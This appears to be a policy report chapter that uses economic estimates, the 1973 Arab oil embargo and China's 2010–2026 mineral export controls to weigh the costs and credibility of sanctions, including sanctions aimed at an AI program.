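*Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues (2026), examines what would happen if importers lost 80 percent of their rare earths, including the magnets made from them. When substitution is difficult, as it probably is in the first year, Japan would lose 1.8 percent of GDP, the United States 1.5 percent and Germany 1.2 percent. American car production would fall by 9 percent. When substitution is easier, over five years or more, the average loss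 falls to 0.006 percent. Nearly all of the difference comes from the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and other inputs. The paper sets this at 0.015 for the difficult case, a value that gives a loss of 25 percent in the car example above.

A partial cutoff would do less harm. *Global implications of export controls on rare earths*, another ECB paper, by Aguilar, Darracq Pariès and colleagues, estimates that strict but incomplete Chinese controls lasting 18 months would cost the United States 0.3 to 0.6 percent of output. It puts the loss from a nearly total ban with little substitution at about 2 percent.

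These losses are in addition to most estimates of a peacetime break. But adding them to Bloomberg's war figure would count some damage twice, because a car factory already stopped by a chip shortage loses no further output when it also runs short of magnets.

### Why $3 trillion at risk is not $3 trillion lost

In 2023 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and the research firm Rhodium Group studied how the G7 might sanction China in a crisis over Taiwan that fell short of war. In the most extreme case, the G7 would cut off China's central bank, finance ministry and four largest commercial banks. Their report, *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan crisis*, estimates that this would put at least $3 trillion of trade and financial flows at immediate risk, a sum it compares to Britain's GDP.

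The $3 trillion figure is the value of payments that might be interrupted, not a loss of GDP. Chinese banks do not regularly report how much cross-border business they handle, so the two groups started with China's total trade and investment flows and assumed that the four banks' share matched their share of the banking system's foreign assets. If a Chinese exporter moves its account to an unsanctioned bank and ships the goods a month late, the whole sale counts as at risk, though little output is lost. If a missing component stops a factory, the lost output may be many times the value of the payment. The figure therefore cannot be used in a cost-benefit analysis or compared with Bloomberg's $10.6 trillion.

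The International Energy Agency has a similar figure for China's rare-earth controls. NAM, an American manufacturers' association, reports in its *Study* that the agency found the controls could put $6.5 trillion of production outside China at risk. That equals about 6 percent of world GDP, several times the loss that Bogmans and colleagues found for even the most exposed countries.

### How the losses divide

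The United States, which would probably have to lead any sanctions on China, has less to lose than most of its allies. The estimates below are shares of GDP, except those from Baqaee and colleagues, which are shares of national expenditure.

| State | Bloomberg Economics: war over Taiwan, first year | Baqaee and colleagues: Western break with China and Russia, long run | Bogmans and colleagues: loss of 80% of rare earths, first year |
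|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.6% | 0.51% | 1.5% |
| Germany | 10.9% (whole EU) | 1.26% | 1.2% |
| Japan | 14.7% | 1.24% | 1.8% |
| South Korea | 23% | not given | not given |
| China | 11% | 2.05% | not given |

Some of the gap in the war column arises because South Korean and Japanese ports would be close to the fighting. The gap in the peacetime column comes from trade alone. Germany and Japan would each lose more than twice as large a share as the United States, and the Netherlands, where ASML builds its lithography machines, would lose more than Germany. German national expenditure was about €3.8 trillion in 2022. To bring Germany's loss down to the American percentage, its allies would have to pay it around €28 billion a year, which they could afford but nobody has promised.

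A country's losses relative to China's also depend on whether it acts alone. Bhattathiripad and Veetil simulated a break between every pair of countries and found that China would lose a smaller share of its activity than any partner except the United States. Vietnam, for example, would lose a tenth of its activity in a break with China. But if the G7 and its allies acted together, Baqaee and colleagues find that China would lose 4.8 percent in the first year, more than any country in the Western group.

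It is uncertain how much more China would lose than the United States. China's loss is about 1.7 times the American loss in Bloomberg's war scenario and 2.3 times in Bhattathiripad and Veetil's break scenario. Al Majalla's *There's no need to fear China's economy* cites research by the political scientist Stephen Brooks that puts the ratio between 5 and 11 for a sudden break between China and the whole West. A ratio that high is plausible if the coalition holds, because China would lose most of its rich customers at once while the United States kept its own.

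Cutting off trade could do the most harm to countries that take no part in it, many of which had little power to break the agreement being enforced. The World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) models a severe split in trade and finance that costs the world up to 6.4 percent of GDP. Countries outside the main blocs, most of them poorer, would lose 10.7 percent, largely because they depend more on foreign capital.

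### Full sanctions and narrow ones

These estimates can replace the invented costs in the condition *pV* + *A* ≥ *C* + *R*. Most assume trade stops in both directions, so they combine the cost of the sanctioning state's own restrictions, *C*, with much of the cost of retaliation, *R*. Suppose again that sanctions have one chance in five of working and that backing down would cost 0.3 percent of GDP.

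A break with China would cost the United States roughly 2.1 percent of output, 0.6 percent from lost trade and 1.5 percent from lost rare earths. Sanctions would then be worthwhile only if stopping the violation were worth at least 9 percent of a year's GDP. Germany would lose 3 percent from trade and 1.2 percent from rare earths, which raises the minimum to 19.5 percent. If losing Taiwanese chips cost the United States as much as Bloomberg's blockade scenario, its minimum would be 14.5 percent. These sums mix different measures of output, so they are only order-of-magnitude estimates. If a catastrophe would cost ten years of output, as in the earlier example, successful sanctions would have to lower its probability by 0.9 percentage points to be worthwhile for the United States and by about 2 points for Germany.

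The first premise, that sanctions cost too much, is only partly right about a full break with China. A break would cause a recession, which would be bad in Germany and probably worse in South Korea, and no government would accept that over an ordinary trade dispute. But rich countries have recovered from losses of this size, and a government that seriously feared a catastrophe could rationally accept a recession to prevent it. The premise is stronger for Taiwan, because an embargo would deprive the sanctioning states of the chips that their own AI industries need. An embargo would also be very risky because the estimates of its effects rely on old data. Baqaee and colleagues used trade figures from 2014, and Bloomberg's data on production links are from 2022, before most of the boom in AI investment. Bloomberg warns that a fall in markets so dependent on AI could make the damage worse than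 it estimates.

Narrow sanctions cost far less. The Atlantic Council and Rhodium considered several:

- **Small banks.** The United States has already cut off the Bank of Kunlun, in 2012, and the Bank of Dandong, in 2017, with almost no effect on world finance. But their customers could still reach foreign money through other Chinese banks.
- **Officials and business leaders.** Travel bans and frozen assets would cost the G7 little. They might cover tens of billions of dollars in foreign wealth, but most of the officials would already agree with the policy, and business leaders have little influence over it.
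- **Whole industries.** Strict export controls on sectors such as chemicals, metals and electronics would disrupt at least $378 billion of trade. About 1.3 million jobs in the G7 depend on the exports it would lose, and more than 15 million jobs in China depend on exports from the same industries. The report considers such controls very unlikely except in an extreme crisis, because Germany, Japan and others have too much at stake.
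- **Aerospace.** China's passenger jets need foreign engines, and only 14 of the 82 main suppliers to its C919 airliner are Chinese. A ban on sales to the two largest Chinese aerospace companies would put just $2.2 billion of G7 exports at risk.

The aerospace ban comes closest to being both cheap for the G7 and damaging to China, and a coalition might look for similar measures against an AI program. The ban would put $2.2 billion of trade at risk, less than 0.01 percent of the G7's combined GDP. That is far below the assumed cost of backing down, so the threat would be credible. But China could retaliate by refusing to buy Western aircraft and parts, which would put another $33 billion of exports at risk, 15 times as much as the ban itself. The total would still be under 0.1 percent of GDP, but the losses would fall on a few companies with influential allies in government. The first premise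 therefore mostly fails for narrow sanctions, and their cost depends mainly on how the target retaliates.

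## The 1973 Arab oil embargo

In October 1973 the Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands, hoping to make Israel give up land it had captured in 1967. The embargo is the classic case of suppliers using a critical input as a weapon. A central state that answered sanctions by withholding chips or minerals would be using the same tactic, so the damage the embargo did and how little the producers gained from it are both relevant here.

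### From October 1973 to March 1974

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, and the United States began flying weapons to Israel about a week later. The Center for Israel Education's *October 17, 1973* describes what followed. On October 17, Arab oil ministers announced a 5 percent cut in exports and recommended an embargo on Israel's allies. On October 19, President Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in emergency aid to Israel. Libya stopped selling oil to the United States that day, and the other Arab exporters did the same the next day. The embargo also covered the Netherlands, Portugal, South Africa and Rhodesia.

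The Dutch had condemned the attack on Israel. *The Netherlands and the Oil Crisis* (Hellema, Wiebes and Witte, 2004) shows from government archives that the Dutch had also secretly sent Israel ammunition and spare parts. Rotterdam was a tempting target in any case, because much of northwestern Europe's oil came through its port.

On November 4 the producers deepened the cut to 25 percent of September's output and planned to cut another 5 percent each month. They sorted their customers into three groups. Embargoed states were to get nothing. "Friendly" states, such as Britain, would in theory get their normal supply. All other states were classed as neutral and had to share what was left, so they bore any further cut.

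A government could improve its standing with the producers by changing what it said about Israel. At a meeting in Vienna in March 1974, the producers lifted the embargo on the United States but kept it on the Netherlands and Denmark. They also moved Italy and West Germany to the friendly group. Dutch diplomats reported that the move was a reward for statements supporting the Arab view of the occupied territories.

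### Why the production cut did the damage

An embargo on named buyers mostly changes who buys from whom. If Saudi Arabia refuses to sell to the United States but pumps as much as before, its oil can go to Italy, for example, and the Iranian oil that Italy no longer needs can go to the United States. The political scientist Roy Licklider (1988) explains in *The Power of Oil* that the Arab producers cut their total exports in 1973 to prevent this rerouting. An earlier embargo, in June 1967, had barely reduced anyone's supply, mainly because each Arab state applied it differently, and it ended within three months.

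The CIA's *International Oil Developments* (1973), a secret bulletin from mid-December, put Arab output at 20.1 million barrels a day in September and 15.5 million in November, a fall of 23 percent. Iran, Nigeria, Indonesia and others made up about a sixth of the loss by pumping more. World output therefore fell only 6.6 percent between September and December, from 57.5 million barrels a day to an estimated 53.7 million.

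The price rose much more than that, from $2.90 a barrel before the embargo to $11.65 in January 1974, according to Scholastic Upfront. Part of the increase was unrelated to the war. The Persian Gulf members of OPEC, the wider group of oil exporters, had already raised the price of Saudi crude from $2.80 to $3.65 on October 16. They included Iran, which took no part in the embargo. The production cut then made buyers desperate, and in December some companies bid as much as $17.40 for Iranian oil. The CIA correctly expected OPEC to use such bids to justify a higher official price.

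Resources' *Forty Years Later an Oil Crisis Retrospective* calls the selective embargo "largely symbolic" and blames the price increase for the economic damage. It is right about the embargo but understates the effect of the production cut, since OPEC could hardly have quadrupled the price in a well-supplied market. The shortage does not fully explain the price increase, however, because the price stayed at three or four times its old level after the embargo ended.

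The producers also had little control over who went short. International oil companies owned or shipped much of the world's non-Arab oil, and they moved it to where Arab oil was missing. The CIA forecast the losses for the first three months of 1974 as a share of expected consumption:

| Region | If companies followed the Arab rules | With the rerouting that companies planned |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 13% | 13% |
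| Western Europe | 18% | 13% |
| Japan | 6% | 19% |
| Other | 6% | 7% |

Japan, which was not under embargo, stood to lose the most, because the oil companies were sending Iranian and Indonesian oil to Rotterdam instead of to Japan. The Arab rules would have cut Rotterdam's normal supply of 3.2 million barrels a day by 2.3 million. The actual loss was probably between 1.0 and 1.3 million, and by the spring Time's *The Netherlands* reported that almost as much crude was arriving as a year earlier. In their book, Hellema and colleagues agree with an Arab account that the embargo on the Netherlands hurt Europe's "friendly" states more than the Dutch.

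Anthony Sampson, a British journalist, reports that American imports of Arab oil fell by 98 percent, from 1.2 million barrels a day to 18,000 by February 1974, but that total American supply fell by only 7.4 percent. The United States was the embargo's main target, but it depended far less on Middle Eastern oil than Western Europe or Japan did. Figures in SIPRI's *Oil and Security* (1974) imply that this oil met about 3 percent of energy needs in the United States, 53 percent in Western Europe and 61 percent in Japan.

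Neither side held together well. Iraq embargoed the United States and the Netherlands, which took 3 percent of its exports, but refused to cut production because it needed the money. *Supply* reports that one trader told Time a tanker could leave Libya, switch its papers and go anywhere. The production cut still worked because Saudi Arabia and Kuwait accounted for about two-thirds of it, which suggests that a coalition can survive some defections if its largest members bear most of the burden.

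The buyers split even faster. The Dutch asked the other members of the European Community for oil, but they refused, partly to protect their standing with the Arab states. Britain also opposed oil companies' efforts to send non-Arab oil to the embargoed countries. The Dutch then threatened to stop exporting natural gas, and their neighbors became more cooperative.

### What the producers gained

The Arab governments wanted Israel to leave the territories it had captured in 1967. They also wanted recognition of Palestinian rights and a change in the status of Jerusalem. Since they could not sway Israel themselves, they pressured countries that might be able to.

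The embargo's quickest results were statements by importing governments. On November 6 the European Community called on Israel to end its "territorial occupation" and said that a peace settlement should take account of the Palestinians' legitimate rights. The producers then exempted the Community's members from the December cut, except for the Netherlands, although it had also signed the statement. Japan issued a similar statement on November 6, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait responded by classing Japan as unfriendly. On November 22 Japan went further, asking Israel to withdraw from all the occupied land and threatening to reconsider relations if Israel refused. It also promised Arab countries up to $3.3 billion in aid, much of which it apparently never paid. The producers declared Japan friendly on Christmas Day, even though it had kept the diplomatic and economic ties with Israel that they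 had reportedly asked it to break.

Israel did not make the withdrawal the Arab oil producers had demanded. In January 1974 it agreed to pull back from part of the Sinai. The U.S. State Department says the promise of a settlement between Israel and Syria was enough to get the embargo lifted in March. Israel and Syria reached that agreement in May, and Israel still held most of the land it had taken in 1967.

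Licklider studied how five targets responded: the United States, the Netherlands, Britain, Canada and Japan. He chose them partly because they differed widely in their dependence on Middle Eastern oil and in how the Arab states treated them. He compared each country's policy toward Israel from 1967 to 1982 and looked for other explanations of any change. He found that the short-term effect on policy was small or negligible. The Dutch had supported a similar UN resolution the year before, Japan never carried out its threat, and the American aim of trading land for peace was older than the embargo. The only change he thought might be more than rhetoric was European governments' refusal to let the United States use their bases to resupply Israel.

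His explanation is domestic politics. To work, sanctions have to change leaders' minds or help someone replace them, and in these countries they did neither. Business groups lobbied for a more pro-Arab policy but had little influence. No prominent politician in any of the five seems to have changed position on the issue, and no party in the Dutch parliament accused the government of bringing the embargo on the country by favoring Israel.

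Others thought the embargo had succeeded. The historian Walter Laqueur wrote in 1974 that it had an enormous impact on West European policy. Klaus Knorr, a scholar of economic power, later listed the events of 1973 among four successful cases of economic coercion, though he doubted that the embargo itself had contributed much. Some evidence in Licklider's own account also points that way. Jimmy Carter became president convinced that he had to settle the Arab-Israeli conflict to prevent another energy crisis, a lasting fear of the sort the producers would have wanted to create. European governments also moved steadily closer to the Palestinian position over the following years. Licklider attributes that mostly to the new wealth of the Arab states, which had become customers that nobody wanted to offend. He is convincing about the winter of 1973–74, but fear and commercial interest are harder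 to separate in the years after.

OPEC's revenues grew from $23 billion in 1972 to $140 billion in 1977, according to *OPEC and the post-war evolution of the oil industry, part 2* (Atkinson, 2024). Selling 23 percent less oil at four times the price brings in about three times as much money. In the inequality used earlier, *C*, the trade that a sanctioning state gives up, was negative because the Arab states profited from carrying out their threat. This made the threat highly credible. It still failed to change much, perhaps because giving in brought so little relief, as friendly states faced the same world price as everyone else.

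The embargo is mixed evidence for the premise about retaliation. Suppliers of a critical input caused a worldwide economic shock, and rich democracies made only verbal concessions on a question that mattered little to most of them. They might be even firmer over an AI violation they considered dangerous. But the worst of the pressure lasted only a few months, and a government that had just imposed sanctions could end its losses by lifting the sanctions, which is easier than reversing a long-standing foreign policy.

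### How the buyers responded

In November 1973 Nixon launched Project Independence, a plan to make the United States self-sufficient in energy by 1980. It failed badly, and the share of its oil that the country imported rose from 36 percent in 1973 to 49 percent twenty years later, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Washington Remembering the 1973 Embargo* (1993).

Cooperation among buyers lasted longer. The International Energy Agency (IEA) began in 1974 with 16 members and a plan for responding jointly to the next disruption. Members must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and in an emergency they release oil or restrain demand together. France, which preferred to deal with the Arab states directly, had refused to join the preparatory talks.

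The buyers also learned to use less oil. *Is Hindsight 20/20?* (Bousso, 2026) describes how American drivers turned to smaller Japanese cars while heavy industry replaced fuel oil with coal and gas. A 1975 American law required new cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985. Western countries also developed new oil fields, many of them offshore, but this was slow even where companies had already found oil. Companies discovered Alaska's Prudhoe Bay field in 1968, Congress cleared the way for a pipeline in November 1973, a month into the embargo, and the oil began to flow in 1977. At its peak in 1988, the pipeline carried about 2 million barrels a day, more than the Arab imports the United States had lost.

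The emergency stocks were tested hardest in 2026, when war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for nearly a fifth of the world's oil, for more than 100 days. In March, IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels, by far their largest release. Together with rerouted shipments and lower demand, the stocks prevented the disaster that many had predicted, though Bousso thinks supplies were close to a tipping point when the strait reopened. Occhino (2026) reports in *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* that by October governments had about 1.1 billion barrels left and the American reserve was at its lowest level since 1982. Stocks on this scale give a coalition months, but not years, to find other suppliers.

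### Oil and AI chips

Licklider lists the reasons oil seemed a potent weapon: industry could not do without it, a few states produced much of it, and nothing could quickly replace it. All of this applies to leading-edge chips. New chip factories, like new oil fields, take years to build, and their production is more concentrated than oil production was. The Arab states pumped 36 percent of the world's oil in September 1973, while Taiwan has 62 percent of cutting-edge logic capacity by the lower of the two estimates given earlier.

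Chips are harder to reroute than oil. Crude oils differ somewhat, but Rotterdam's refineries could use Iranian oil in place of Saudi oil. A contract chipmaker such as TSMC makes each customer's design with the chipmaker's own manufacturing process, so a customer it turned away would have to redesign its chip for another factory, if one could make it at all. Governments can also license chip exports buyer by buyer, as China does with rare earths. Selective embargoes were the weak part of the Arab plan, but they could therefore work well for chips, without suppliers having to cut off the whole world. Suppliers would get no windfall from higher prices, but while chips are scarce they could sell the freed capacity to other customers and lose little.

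This advantage is greatest for factory capacity and lithography machines. Finished AI chips are more like oil, because Nvidia sells the same models to many customers. A reseller can pass chips on more easily than a tanker captain could disguise a cargo of oil. A company under embargo can also rent computing power in another country without moving any chips.

A chip embargo would also disrupt existing operations more slowly than an oil embargo. A refinery uses up its oil and needs more the next week, so the cuts of October 1973 were hurting by December. Installed chips keep working, so a chip embargo would slow the expansion of a country's computing capacity long before it stopped a training run.

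## Chinese mineral export restrictions, 2010 to 2026

China licenses its mineral exports, so it can choose which buyers face shortages, which the Arab oil producers could not do in 1973. Since 2023 it has used these licenses mainly as counter-sanctions against American restrictions on chips and trade. This is the best evidence that a state at the center of AI supply chains will retaliate. In 2025 the Chinese restrictions stopped some car production and were one reason the United States postponed one of its own export rules.

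### Why refining matters more than mining

The rare earths are 17 metals. Neodymium and praseodymium go into the strongest permanent magnets, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps those magnets from weakening when hot. Electric cars, wind turbines and guided missiles need these magnets. Data centers use them in hard drives and cooling fans, and chip factories use them in the motors that position wafers. Yttrium, another rare earth, goes into heat-resistant coatings for jet engines and protective linings for the machines that etch circuits.

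Engineers combine gallium with nitrogen to make chips that convert electric power efficiently. They combine it with arsenic to make radio chips and the lasers that send data through optical fiber. Germanium goes into the fiber and infrared lenses. The processor in an AI server is mostly silicon, so a mineral embargo would first affect the equipment that makes, powers and connects the processors.

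Rare earths are fairly common in the earth's crust, but they are hard to separate because they occur together and behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Refiners dissolve the ore and may need hundreds of extraction steps to get pure elements. *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026), from the newsletter Global Rift, cites International Energy Agency estimates that China accounts for about 60 percent of the mining of magnet metals, 91 percent of the refining and 94 percent of magnet production. A country that opens its own mine may therefore still have to send the ore to China for refining.

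Gallium and germanium are rarely mined on their own. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminum ore, and germanium comes mostly from zinc smelting. Many countries process both ores, but few have built the equipment to recover the small amounts of gallium and germanium in them.

### The 2010 dispute with Japan

On September 7, 2010, a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard ships near islands that Japan controls and China claims. Japan arrested the captain. About two weeks later, traders reported that Chinese customs officers were holding back rare earths bound for Japan. Japan released the captain on September 24, just after the news broke.

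China may not have embargoed rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, although many people treat the episode as the first time it used rare earths as a weapon. China denied ordering an embargo. In 2013, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston reported no general fall in rare-earth deliveries to Japanese ports after the collision. China had also cut its export quotas for all countries by about 40 percent in July 2010, before the boats collided, so buyers would have faced a shortage even without an embargo.

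Even if Chinese officials held back shipments, Japan released the captain before a shortage could have done much damage. Japan might have been reacting to the threat of a shortage, but China had also broken off high-level talks and detained several Japanese citizens, so the case is weak evidence that mineral embargoes work. Japan did start financing suppliers elsewhere in response.

### Gallium and germanium, 2023 and 2024

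China's next restrictions were official and public. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and on June 30, 2023, the Netherlands announced that more of ASML's lithography machines would need export licenses. Three days later China said that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licenses from August 1. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August, but shipments resumed as officials granted licenses. Neither the United States nor the Netherlands withdrew its controls.

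On December 2, 2024, the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and blacklisted about 140 more companies. China replied the next day with an order that went beyond licensing by refusing, in principle, all exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. The order also imposed stricter checks on American buyers of graphite and threatened to punish anyone in another country who passed the banned goods on to Americans. This threat was an extraterritorial control, a rule by which one state restricts trade between parties outside its territory.

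Traders got around the ban. Reuters reported in 2025 that American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico had risen sharply, and much of that oxide was probably Chinese. The expected damage was also small. The U.S. Geological Survey had estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would lower American GDP by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent. That estimate may be too low if a factory cannot get the metal at any price. Still, the American government evidently thought it could tolerate the ban, and it kept its chip controls.

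### Rare-earth licensing, April 2025

Rare earths gave China much more leverage. On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced steep tariffs on nearly every country. Two days later, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and for magnets containing them. The rule applied to buyers in every country, and officials were slow to approve applications.

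Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks. *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett 2026), a briefing for the monitoring group Global Trade Alert, reports that some manufacturers had only about a week's supply. Suzuki stopped making one model in Japan, and carmakers in India cut output. According to *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the disruption also threatened to halt car production in the United States and Europe. The Trump administration quickly negotiated a 90-day truce to get exports moving again.

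China also won concessions on technology. In late May the United States restricted sales of chip design software to China, then lifted the restriction in early July after China agreed to speed up licenses. Later that month it allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 AI chip to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the deal over magnets, which makes it the most direct case of mineral controls loosening a restriction on AI. But the administration might have allowed the sales anyway, because Nvidia had lobbied hard for them and some American officials wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips.

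### The October 2025 rule and the Busan truce

On September 30, 2025, the U.S. Commerce Department published a rule that extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Evenett notes that this would have added thousands of Chinese groups. On October 9, China announced its broadest export controls yet. It added five more rare earths to the minerals it restricted and limited the transfer of refining and magnet-making technology, which would have made it harder for other countries to build their own industry.

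The most ambitious part was another extraterritorial control. From December 1, a foreign company would need Chinese approval to export a magnet if Chinese heavy rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of its value or if it was made with Chinese technology. China would refuse most licenses for military users and review semiconductor applications case by case. On one reading that Evenett cites, an American factory might have needed China's permission to send a processor to an American laboratory.

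The United States had long applied similar rules to foreign chips made with American technology. It answered China's version by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff. On October 30, Trump and President Xi Jinping met near Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a one-year truce. China suspended the October controls and promised general licenses, which let an exporter ship a set amount to a regular customer over a year. In return, the United States suspended its blacklist extension. The two sides also made deals on tariffs, port fees, farm goods and the ownership of TikTok. In November, China also suspended its 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports.

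China did well in this exchange, because it gave up a 0.1 percent rule that had never taken effect while the United States gave up a blacklist extension that was already in force. Counts of imposed sanctions leave out successes like this one. But the truce mostly restored the situation of early September. The United States kept its older chip controls and blacklist, and China kept the licensing it had begun in April.

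### The halt in Nexperia's exports

China also retaliated with measures other than mineral restrictions. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes transistors and other simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government used a law on the availability of essential goods to bar Nexperia from changing its assets, business or staff for a year. It cited poor governance and a risk to Europe's chip supply. The American blacklist probably played a part, because Wingtech was already on it and the new rule extended it to Nexperia.

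In early October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. About 70 percent of the company's shipments had come from a single plant in Dongguan that packages and tests chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Carmakers warned of stoppages within weeks, and Honda cut production in North America. After the Busan meeting China allowed exports for civilian use again, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order.

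Wingtech still did not regain control of Nexperia. In October an Amsterdam court had suspended Wingtech's controlling shareholder, Zhang Xuezheng, as a director of Nexperia and placed nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights under independent administration. The government could withdraw its own order but not the court's. Nexperia has since split in two. The Dutch side no longer supplies wafers to Dongguan and is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. The Chinese side has found Chinese wafer makers and expects its three main product lines to have a fully domestic supply chain by the end of 2026.

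The court tightened its restrictions on November 11, 2026. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech now faces fines of up to €300 million if it obstructs Nexperia. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech in Amsterdam, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026), and Wingtech is seeking about $1.2 billion in a Chinese court. Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* reports that Wingtech's revenue fell 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026. China's retaliation made the Dutch government retreat within two months, but Wingtech still suffered heavy losses.

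### The truce at the end of 2026

Both governments kept the Busan truce for its full year, then extended it by only two months. On November 9, 2026, China prolonged the suspension of its October 2025 controls until January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published the same day, suspended the expansion of the US blacklist to affiliates until the same date. Both governments also prolonged their suspensions of some other trade measures, Ma (2026) reports in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*.

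Ten days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting was friendly but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. On November 24 China extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials until January 27, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The suspension covers only one clause of the 2024 order, and another clause still bars sales of goods with military uses to the American armed forces.

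Nothing had changed by December 1, when Global Rift published *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China never suspended the licensing of seven rare earths that it began in April 2025, so it can approve fewer applications to reduce a particular buyer's supplies without breaking the truce.

### Who received the magnets

Evenett tested whether China has done this. He compared Chinese customs data for the six months after the Busan meeting (November 2025 to April 2026) with the average for the same months in the four previous years.

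| Destination | Weight of Chinese rare-earth magnets received, compared with the earlier average |
|---|---|
| Japan | 50% more |
| European Union | 36% more |
| South Korea | 29% more |
| Southeast Asia (ASEAN members) | 22% more |
| United Kingdom | 4% less |
| United States | 9% less |
| World | 25% more |

World shipments reached 33.2 million kilograms, the most in any of the five periods, while shipments to the United States were at their lowest, 3.06 million. Evenett suggests that China may have been punishing the United States for starting the trade war, and that the uneven pattern looks like an attempt to divide China's customers. But he cannot see which license applications China refused, and American companies may have ordered less or bought Chinese magnets through other countries. A 9 percent shortfall also would not stop many factories.

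Later figures do not suggest that supply tightened for American magnet buyers. MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) reports that exports fell sharply to 512 tonnes in August 2026, 20 percent less than in July. That is almost exactly the monthly average in Evenett's six months, so July was unusually high.

The American shortage of yttrium is much worse. Evenett finds that China sent the United States no yttrium metal in the six months, after sending at least 1,000 kilograms in each of the earlier periods. CSIS, however, counts 333 tons of yttrium in the eight months before the April 2025 restrictions, 17 tons between April and December 2025, and 20 tons in February 2026 alone. February 2026 falls within Evenett's six months, so the two sources cannot both be right if they are counting the same product.

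The Evenett and CSIS figures probably do not contradict each other. Evenett counts refined metals and magnets but leaves out oxides and other compounds. CSIS does not specify the product, but its tonnages are so large that they probably consist mostly of yttrium oxide, which manufacturers use for engine coatings. If so, shipments of the metal stopped, while shipments of the oxide fell by about 95 percent and then partly recovered. The 20 tons in February were about half the monthly average before the restrictions.

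Prices also suggest that China is limiting supply and that American demand has not disappeared. *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026) reports that on November 17, 2026, high-purity yttrium oxide cost about $1,650 a kilogram in North America and $9 in China. China can threaten a large industry while giving up little trade. At the Chinese price, all 333 tons would have been worth only $3 million, yet CSIS reports that aerospace manufacturers are rationing yttrium and may have to pause some production.

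### Did China squeeze Japan?

CSIS also states that China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2026 to discourage it from supporting Taiwan. This seems to contradict Evenett, who finds that Japan's magnet purchases rose by a larger percentage than those of any other major buyer. He finds no support in the data for the claim that China cut Japan off after its prime minister's remarks about Taiwan.

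Part of the answer is that Evenett's six months include two months before the new restrictions on Japan began in January (Hsiao, 2026, *China's magnet exports hit record highs*), and his data end in April. In July China sent Japan 111 tons of magnets, 52 percent less than a year earlier (News On Japan, *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July*). Shipments rose to 212 tons in August, still 17 percent less than a year earlier and about 9 percent below the monthly average in Evenett's period.

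The choice of products also matters, because Evenett's data cover neither rare-earth compounds nor tungsten. Japan received no tungsten carbide, a hard material for cutting tools, for six straight months up to July. China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026) reports that in August Japan's imports of Chinese rare-earth compounds were 48 percent lower than a year earlier, and those of unwrought tungsten were 95 percent lower.

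CSIS is therefore probably right that China put pressure on Japan, but this was not a general rare-earth embargo. Evenett rightly warns against reading too much into any one month, because shipments of some rare-earth metals often fall to zero for non-political reasons. Six months without tungsten carbide shipments are stronger evidence of pressure than one month of low magnet shipments.

### How much leverage the controls gave China

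The second premise, that China will retaliate, is correct. China took one day to retaliate in December 2024 and less than two weeks in April and October 2025. Its threats are also credible because it loses almost no revenue by withholding some yttrium, whereas the United States would forgo far more if it stopped selling AI chips.

The record is less clear on whether retaliation makes the other side give in. China won no visible concessions with its gallium and germanium controls. With its 2025 rare-earth controls, it won a truce, the return of design software and a delay in the blacklist extension. CSIS concludes that the rare-earth controls have repeatedly restrained the United States from using its own economic weapons. These gains are real, and China won them from a much larger economy than its other targets. But most of the American concessions were on recent measures that the US government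 could postpone without much embarrassment.

The damage so far is also well short of the worst case, because China has not tried anything close to the 80 percent cut that Bogmans and colleagues modeled. It might in a serious confrontation, so the threat can restrain a government even though actual losses have been small. A complete cutoff would also do much more harm to China, since its magnet makers would lose customers and the United States would have little reason left to hold back its own sanctions. Each new restriction also gives buyers a reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere.

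Strict controls are also difficult to run. In October 2025 the European Union's trade commissioner said that China had approved only half of license applications and that the system could not process all the paperwork. The approval rate later rose to about 75 percent. Tracing ten cents' worth of dysprosium through every foreign magnet would have taken far more work, much of it by companies that did not want to help. The price gap for yttrium oxide also creates a strong incentive to smuggle it.

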